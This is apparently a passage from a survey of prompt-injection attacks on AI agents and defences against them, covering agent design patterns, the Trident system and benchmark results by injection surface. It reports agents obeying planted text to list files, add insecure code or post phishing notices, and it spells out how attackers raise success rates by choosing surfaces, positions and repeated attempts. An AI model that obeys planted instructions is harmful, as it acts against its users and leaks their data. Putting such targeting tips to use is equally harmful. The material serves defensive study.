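A finer approach lets an agent read untrusted text but limits what the text can influence. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, set out a principle for this. Once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it should be impossible for that input to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They describe six designs that follow the principle to different degrees:

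| Design | What the agent does | What planted text can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | Picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it is in the results |
| Plan-then-execute | Fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted | The contents of a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | Sends each document to a separate model that returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer about that document |
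| Dual LLM | Lets a model without tools read the text, and handles the results without looking at them | The contents of those results |
| Code-then-execute | Writes a program for the task, then runs it on the untrusted data | The data that the program processes |
| Context minimisation | Deletes the user's message once it has served its purpose | The action chosen before the deletion |

The last design mainly protects against instructions in the user's own message, including ones that the user has pasted in by accident.

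In one example of plan-then-execute, a user asks the agent to send today's schedule to their boss. The agent plans two steps, reading the calendar and emailing the boss at a known address, and carries them out whatever the calendar contains. A planted invitation can't add a third step or change the recipient, but it can change the email's contents.

In the dual LLM design, which Willison proposed in 2023, a model without tools might extract an email address from a stranger's message. Ordinary software stores the address and gives the planning model only a name for it, such as "variable 1". The planning model can output a command to send a message to variable 1, but it never receives the stranger's text, so instructions in that text can't influence it. But if the stranger supplied the wrong address, the message will still go there.

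Beurer-Kellner and colleagues present this loss of flexibility as an acceptable tradeoff. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to become reliably safe with current kinds of models, so developers should build narrower ones. A fixed plan works for sending a schedule but not for handling the caterer's email, because the steps needed depend on what the email says.

### Trident's labels and budgets

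*Trident* is designed to handle that case by dividing the agent into three models. One plans and proposes actions but never reads untrusted text directly. Another reads the untrusted text but has no tools. The third writes the security policy for the task using only trusted inputs, namely the user's request, the administrator's standing rules and the tool descriptions. Ordinary software, called the reference monitor, checks everything the three models produce.

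The monitor labels every stored value as trusted or untrusted. A value is trusted only if it came from a trusted source and nothing untrusted affected it. For example, mail servers record who sent each message, and *Trident* treats that record as reliable. But if the agent searches the text of all messages, a stranger can influence which message comes up, so the sender's address in the result starts out as untrusted.

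Labels matter when the agent acts. In *Trident*'s example, a user asks the agent to deal with a caterer's invoice that the user's manager forwarded. A planted line gives new bank details. The payment rule accepts account numbers only from the company's own vendor records, so the monitor blocks payment to the new account. The amount can come from the invoice because no trusted record contains it, but the rule sets a maximum of $5,000. A dishonest caterer could still overcharge up to that limit.

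The planning model has to learn something from the email, or it couldn't plan. It asks questions with a fixed set of possible answers, and the monitor charges each answer against a budget measured in bits:

cost of an answer = log₂(number of allowed answers)

Telling the planner whether an email contains an invoice uses 1 bit of the information budget, and telling it which of three known vendors sent the email uses about 1.58 bits. These answers have six possible combinations, so a stranger who controls the whole email can choose among at most six messages to the planner. A separate budget covers feedback, such as whether an action succeeded. If the two budgets are β and σ bits, a computer-checked proof shows that, with everything else held constant, an attacker can bring about at most 2^(β+σ) different courses of action.

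This is a much stronger result than an attack success rate, since it holds for any wording, even if all three models misbehave. But it counts the possible courses of action and doesn't measure how bad they are. With 10 bits, an attacker has up to 1,024 options and needs only one that causes harm, so the policies still have to rule out the dangerous ones. The count also leaves out text that the planner never sees. Two emails with different bodies can count as the same course of action, so a stranger might still influence what a reply contains.

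The researchers tested *Trident* on 45 tasks with four models. They avoided the newest models because those already resist the kinds of attack in the tests. Under attack, the agent completed 54% to 74% of tasks, depending on the model, and its average was higher than with any other defence they tried. No attack succeeded when a person could review unusual actions. These runs used budgets too large to have any effect, and the researchers replayed them afterwards with smaller ones. The completion rates therefore reflect the effect of the labels and policies, but not the effect of a tight budget. An agent that fails a quarter to nearly half of its tasks would frustrate many users, though these tasks were deliberately hard and included attacks.

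*Trident* also acknowledges that for some requests, such as "Do what Jane's email says," no policy can always separate what the user wanted from what an attacker added. If the user instead names the event and the account to pay from, the monitor can enforce those details.

### Can an administrator trust a calendar?

*Trident* depends entirely on its labels being right. Every source starts as untrusted, but an administrator can declare one trusted if no attacker can write to it. *Trident*'s examples are the user's own calendar and an internal directory.

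A typical calendar fails that condition. Two of Google's three invitation settings let other people add events directly. Under the strictest, an event is added only after the user responds, but people accept meetings without reading the whole description, and the organiser can usually edit it later. Other people can also edit a shared calendar directly. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues took the safer view in their schedule example and treated the calendar as a possible source of attack.

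The directory may not pass either, because many companies let employees edit parts of their own profile, such as a job title or short biography.

Wrongly declaring a source trusted does more damage than letting one bad event through. Text from a trusted source goes straight to the planning model without counting against the budget, so the limit on an attacker's influence no longer covers it. The mistake can also remove the human check. When an action falls outside the policy for the current task but within the administrator's standing rules, the monitor normally prompts the user for approval. If every input to the action is trusted, the monitor approves it on the user's behalf.

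Suppose a stranger's invitation tells the agent to share a list of attendees and their dietary needs with the whole company. The standing rules in *Trident*'s example allow sharing within the company, so they wouldn't stop this. The policy for the task would, but if the list came from a trusted file, the monitor would treat the request as free of outside influence and approve it without showing the user. The proof still holds, because it assumes that trusted declarations are sound.

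An administrator could avoid most of this by trusting individual events instead of the whole calendar. *Trident* already relies on mail servers to record senders accurately. Similarly, if a calendar reliably recorded who created each event, the administrator could trust only the user's own events. Even those may include a paragraph that the user pasted from someone's email. The safest fields to trust are probably those that can't hold prose, such as the start and end times.

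## Do agents trust some sources more than others?

An administrator can declare a calendar trusted, but the model that reads it may still follow instructions from some sources more often than others, regardless of that label. It might follow a sentence in a project's setup notes and ignore the same sentence in a spreadsheet. A test of this has to count only the runs in which the model read the planted text. Otherwise, agents will seem to distrust a source that they seldom open.

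### Where the early benchmarks put the text

In 2024, researchers mostly studied whether agents would follow planted instructions at all. Two benchmarks from that year, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, set the pattern for later tests. InjecAgent gave the model a tool output that contained the planted instruction. AgentDojo simulated a user's mail, files, workplace messages, bank account and travel plans, and put attackers' text in places like hotel reviews, emails, shared documents and bank transfer memos.

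These choices were sensible, since an outsider could plausibly write to most of these places. But the researchers chose each place by hand to suit the task, and didn't systematically test the same text in different places. If attacks work more often through hotel reviews than through emails, the reviews might be the cause, but so might a different user task or an easier attacker goal.

The tasks were also short, so an agent saw few sources in each run. In their review of 78 papers, Wang and colleagues add that benchmarks and defences relied mostly on handwritten attack templates, although 14 of the 37 attack papers they collected used automated search to find better wording.

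### One instruction in 36 places

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where You Inject Matters*, kept the text the same and moved it. They built three testbeds with ten tasks each, all long enough to take the agent through several sources:

- In the coding tasks, the agent completes two to five programming jobs in one repository. The planted text can go in any of 19 files.
- In the tool-use tasks, it runs six to eight AgentDojo errands in a row, with 13 possible places for the text.
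- In the workflow tasks, it does office work across GitHub, Slack, the wiki service Confluence and the issue tracker Jira, with one place in each.

That makes 30 tasks and 36 places, which the researchers call surfaces. They gave the attacker 24 goals and put the attacker's text at the start, middle or end of each surface. Scripts checked whether the attacker had achieved the goal, for example whether a file was missing or a payment had gone out, so the scores don't depend on another model's judgment.

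Their main measure is a conditional attack success rate:

ASR(ℓ) = P(attack succeeds | agent read the planted text at ℓ)

Here ℓ is the surface and the position in it. The researchers counted the text as read if it appeared word for word in what the agent had retrieved. The measure leaves out the writing and fetching steps of the four-step chain and combines the last two.

### What GPT-5.4 did with a README

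The differences were clearest in the coding tasks. GPT-5.4 followed the planted text 2.6 times as often when it was in a documentation file (the README, which introduces a project, or the TODO list) as when it was in a code or data file. The table shows the four attacker goals that succeeded at least occasionally, along with results for the same text in the user's own request.

| Where the text was | List all the project's files | Add insecure database code | Copy the system's account file | Write discriminatory selection code |
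|---|---|---|---|---|
| README | 86% | 79% | 17% | 0% |
| TODO list | 61% | 59% | 0% | 4% |
| Data file | 30% | 28% | 5% | 5% |
| Code file | 19% | 11% | 2% | 10% |
| User's request | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The 2.6-fold average comes almost entirely from the first two goals, which look like ordinary programming work. For the discriminatory code, the order is roughly reversed, though the rates are low. The other three goals, such as deleting the account file, succeeded at most 2% of the time from any file. GPT-5.4 seems to give extra weight to instructions in a README mainly when a README might plausibly contain them. Similarly, shopping agents were easiest to mislead when the attacker's goal resembled the user's.

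In the workflow tasks, GPT-5.4 was harder to fool. The attackers' most successful goal was getting a phishing notice into the agent's own Slack summary and wiki page. This worked in 23% of cases when the instructions were planted in a GitHub review comment, 17% in a Slack message, 9% in a Confluence page and never in a Jira ticket. No other goal succeeded more than 7% of the time from any of these four sources.

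GPT-5.4 almost never followed the planted text in the tool-use tasks, so the results by surface for those tasks come from GPT-4o, a much older model. Each range covers four groups of attacker goals.

| Source | What contained the planted text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages and reviews | Two web pages, a hotel review and a restaurant review | 55–64% |
| Local files and bank transfers | Two notices from a landlord, and a payment memo | 38–48% |
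| Calendar | Descriptions of a meeting and a class | 37–49% |
| Cloud drive | A feedback table, a recipe and a list of tips | 13–50% |
| Email | A fake Facebook notification | 19–36% |

GPT-4o therefore followed text from the open web more readily than text from the user's mailbox. We'd expect the opposite if models trusted private sources more. But the email row is based on a single message, a fake Facebook notification, which might make a model more suspicious than a note from a colleague would. A fair test of email would need dozens of different messages.

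Position mattered too. In the tool-use tasks, instructions planted at the end of a surface succeeded 51.2% of the time, against 39.5% at the start. The gap was smaller in the workflow tasks (5.7% against 2.3%) and negligible in the coding tasks. The bottom of a long thread may therefore be the best place for an attacker's comment, unless the software cuts it off.

### Ignored, but seldom refused

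When GPT-4o read the attacker's instruction in the tool-use tasks but the attack failed, it ignored the instruction and continued its task in 81.3% of cases, explicitly rejected it in 0.7%, and tried but failed to follow it in 18.0%. In the failed attacks on GPT-5.4, the model ignored the instruction in 66.8% of cases and rejected it in 33.2%.

When an agent silently ignores an attack, its user never finds out, and the planted text stays in place, where the next agent may follow it. Researchers also learn very little, because they can't tell from the agent's silence whether the model detected the command and discounted it or barely registered it.

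### Different agents, different habits

Guo and colleagues tested eight models. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 followed the text in 0% to 2.6% of cases in every testbed. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed it in 67.0% of coding cases, 65.3% of workflow cases and 19.3% of tool-use cases. In the first two testbeds, the Claude models ran on Anthropic's agent software and the others ran on OpenAI's, which may account for some of the difference.

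The models also differed in which surfaces were weakest. GPT-4o was most vulnerable to web pages, local files and reviews, while Gemini was more vulnerable to cloud documents and calendar entries. Like GPT-5.4, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5-mini followed documentation more than code or data.

Gemini's results show why how often an agent reads a source needs to be considered separately from how often it follows instructions there. Gemini often followed planted text when it read it in a README or TODO list, but it opened those files in fewer than 5% of its runs, compared with 77–88% for code and data files. Text planted in a README could therefore succeed in at most one run in twenty, so an attacker who ranked files only by how often Gemini followed the text in them would pick the wrong one.

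Knowing which surfaces work can help an attacker a lot. In one set of tests on GPT-4o, moving the same text from a random surface to the one with the best record raised its success rate from 38.8% to 77.1%. In another, the rate rose from 25.6% to 34.7%. Choosing a surface based on past results seems to work better than reasoning about which one is best. GPT-5.4's first choice of surface for a tool-use attack succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 53% for a simple ranking based on past results.

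The near-zero rates for the newest models may understate their vulnerability. The published template poses as a note from the user and addresses the model as GPT-4. AgentDojo has also been public since 2024, and developers may have trained their models to resist attacks in its style. Guo and colleagues trained an attacker against GPT-4o and then tried it on GPT-5.4 without further training. It succeeded in 33.3% of 30 new cases, while three standard templates in the same places failed every time. GPT-5.4's 0.3% rate in the main tool-use test therefore reflects the age of the template more than the model's resistance to a capable attacker.

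### Is it habit or attention?

Guo and colleagues call the differences between surfaces a "trust region effect", but they infer the trust from behaviour and leave its cause open.

One possible cause is that models have learned where instructions normally appear. READMEs often contain installation instructions and TODO lists consist of tasks, while a column of temperatures contains no instructions. A model trained on millions of such files might give more weight to a command in a README. Slack messages and code review comments also contain many requests, which fits the workflow results. The Jira result doesn't fit, because a ticket's description usually sets out work to be done, yet GPT-5.4 followed instructions there least often. The GPT-4o results don't fit well either, since people put requests in emails far more often than in restaurant reviews.

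The other possibility is that agents read some surfaces more closely. A search for the exact text shows that it reached the context window, but not how much it affected what the model did next. The coding tasks may have steered the model's attention, because each began with an instruction to look around the project and skim the relevant files, including setup notes and documentation. An agent given that instruction would look to the README for guidance but read a data file only for its contents. The user had arguably also given the README some authority, which makes the two explanations harder to separate.

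Shorter tasks, which leave less text competing for the model's attention, were also easier to attack. GPT-5.4 followed 23.8% of the planted texts it read when the coding task was a single job, and 10.7% when it combined four or five. Other results are evidence against the attention explanation. The researchers ran one workflow task 1,440 times, in every possible reading order, and the attack's success rate ranged only from 3.5% to 6.8% depending on when the agent reached the planted text. Success rates varied a little more across sources, from 1.4% for Jira to 6.9% for Slack, but the margins of error overlap even for those two. File length had at most a weak effect.

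A few experiments could distinguish the explanations:

- Plant a harmless fact in each place and ask the agent about it later. If the agent remembers the fact equally well from a data file and a README but obeys commands only in the README, closer reading can't be the reason.
- Swap the file names and leave the contents alone. A habit tied to the name "README" should move with the name.
- Remove the opening advice about documentation. If the gap shrinks, the user's wording was responsible for part of it.

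Researchers could also look inside the model with Ye and colleagues' role probes, which detect whether a model registers a passage as coming from its user. The probes could show whether the same sentence looks more like a user's request to the model in a README than in a data file. Ye and colleagues found that style can outweigh a role label, but that doesn't answer this question, because moving a sentence to another file also changes the text around it.

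The answer would matter to developers because they could train a model out of a bad habit, but an agent has to read some files closely to do its job.

### What the companies' own tests show

AI companies publish injection results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, but the coverage is uneven. VentureBeat compared the documents available around June 2026 and found that Anthropic reported results for tool use, coding, browsing and computer use (operating a graphical interface). OpenAI reported only one score, for connectors against known attacks. Google had published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

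The conditions vary so much that the percentages mean little without them. "Safeguards" here are protections added around the model.

| Setting | Model | Conditions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | Claude Opus 4.5 | Adaptive attacker, 100 attempts per environment, model alone | 8.0% of attacks |
| Browser | Claude Opus 4.5 | The same attacker, improved safeguards on | 1.4% of attacks |
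| Browser | Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Coding | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 200 attempts, no safeguards | 0% |
| Graphical interface | Claude Opus 4.6 | One attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
| Graphical interface | Claude Opus 4.6 | 200 attempts, no safeguards | 78.6% |
| Graphical interface | Claude Opus 4.6 | 200 attempts, safeguards on | 57.1% |
| Coding, tool use and computer use together | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Collected attacks, 15 attempts per scenario, safeguards on | 8.5% |

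The Opus 4.5 figures come from Anthropic, and VentureBeat took the Opus 4.6 figures from that model's system card. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a constrained coding environment but eventually gave way to most attacks on a graphical interface. This gap is much larger than the one between a README and a data file. But the attacks and tasks also differed between the two settings, so the gap doesn't show whether the model trusts screens more than code.

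Opus 5 did much better. Anthropic reports that the model's largest gains over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, were in coding, computer use and browsing. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, it also did well in a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, where the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0%. "Solved" is a strong claim to base on 129 browser scenarios, but it is real progress that no attack succeeded in a test every earlier model had failed.

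OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks in OpenAI's internal tests of indirect injection, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in Gray Swan's test, which used 1,810 attacks from its 2026 competitions, at least one of 15 attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time, down from 27.0%. The internal tests use GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses to train its models, so Astra had trained against an attacker very like the one that tested it. Gray Swan's figure is probably a better indication of how Astra would do against an unfamiliar attacker. That figure can't safely be compared with the 2.0% for Opus 5, because the attacks and safeguards may have differed.

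OpenAI has also dropped its connectors test because recent models had nearly perfect scores. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports the same problem with common robustness tests in general. Nearly perfect scores are a fair reason to retire a test of known attacks, but dropping this one leaves no separate score for mail and workplace chat, where agents are likely to encounter planted text beside private data.

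Another of OpenAI's tests nearly separates how often agents encounter planted instructions from how often they follow them. An agent with a browsing task could reach a simulated message board that the user hadn't mentioned, full of messages encouraging it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra each found the board in at least 97.5% of runs. Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none, although Astra still interacted with the board 27% of the time. Because both models found the board about equally often, the difference must come from what they did afterward.

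Results for Astra, the strongest model, don't carry over to cheaper ones. GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks and GPT-6 Luna 95.80%, according to 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*. Luna, which OpenAI gave to free users in October, failed about 20 times as often as Astra. It may also be slightly worse than its predecessor. GPT-5.6 Luna failed 2.94% of the time, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, compared with 4.20% for GPT-6 Luna, though OpenAI may have made the test harder in between. TechRepublic notes that these rates describe test environments and don't give the probability of a real breach.

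Both companies have since published cards for newer models, including Anthropic's for Claude Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), so these results describe earlier models.

### Why a low rate can become a high one

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, the same formula used for an unread email's chance of exposure.

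The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from Gray Swan that we can compare with the formula. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, so the formula predicts a success rate of 1 − 0.953¹⁰, or 38%, for ten attempts and more than 99% for 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%.

The formula works fairly well for ten attempts but badly for 100, probably because 4.7% is an average over very different situations. In some, attacks succeed after a few tries, and in others almost nothing works, so the later attempts are mostly repeated failures on the hard cases. Assuming independence therefore overestimates the risk over long runs. But 63% is still more than 13 times the single-attempt rate, so a company that published only the single-attempt rate would mislead its customers.

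Anthropic's 1.4% for Opus 4.5 is the share of individual attacks that worked, with up to 100 attacks in each environment. It doesn't measure how many environments had at least one successful attack, which a user facing a persistent attacker would want to know.

Repeated attempts are also riskier for the attacker in some sources than in others. A stranger can email a hundred different wordings and lose nothing if a filter catches most of them, but an employee would have to post a hundred strange messages where colleagues can see them.
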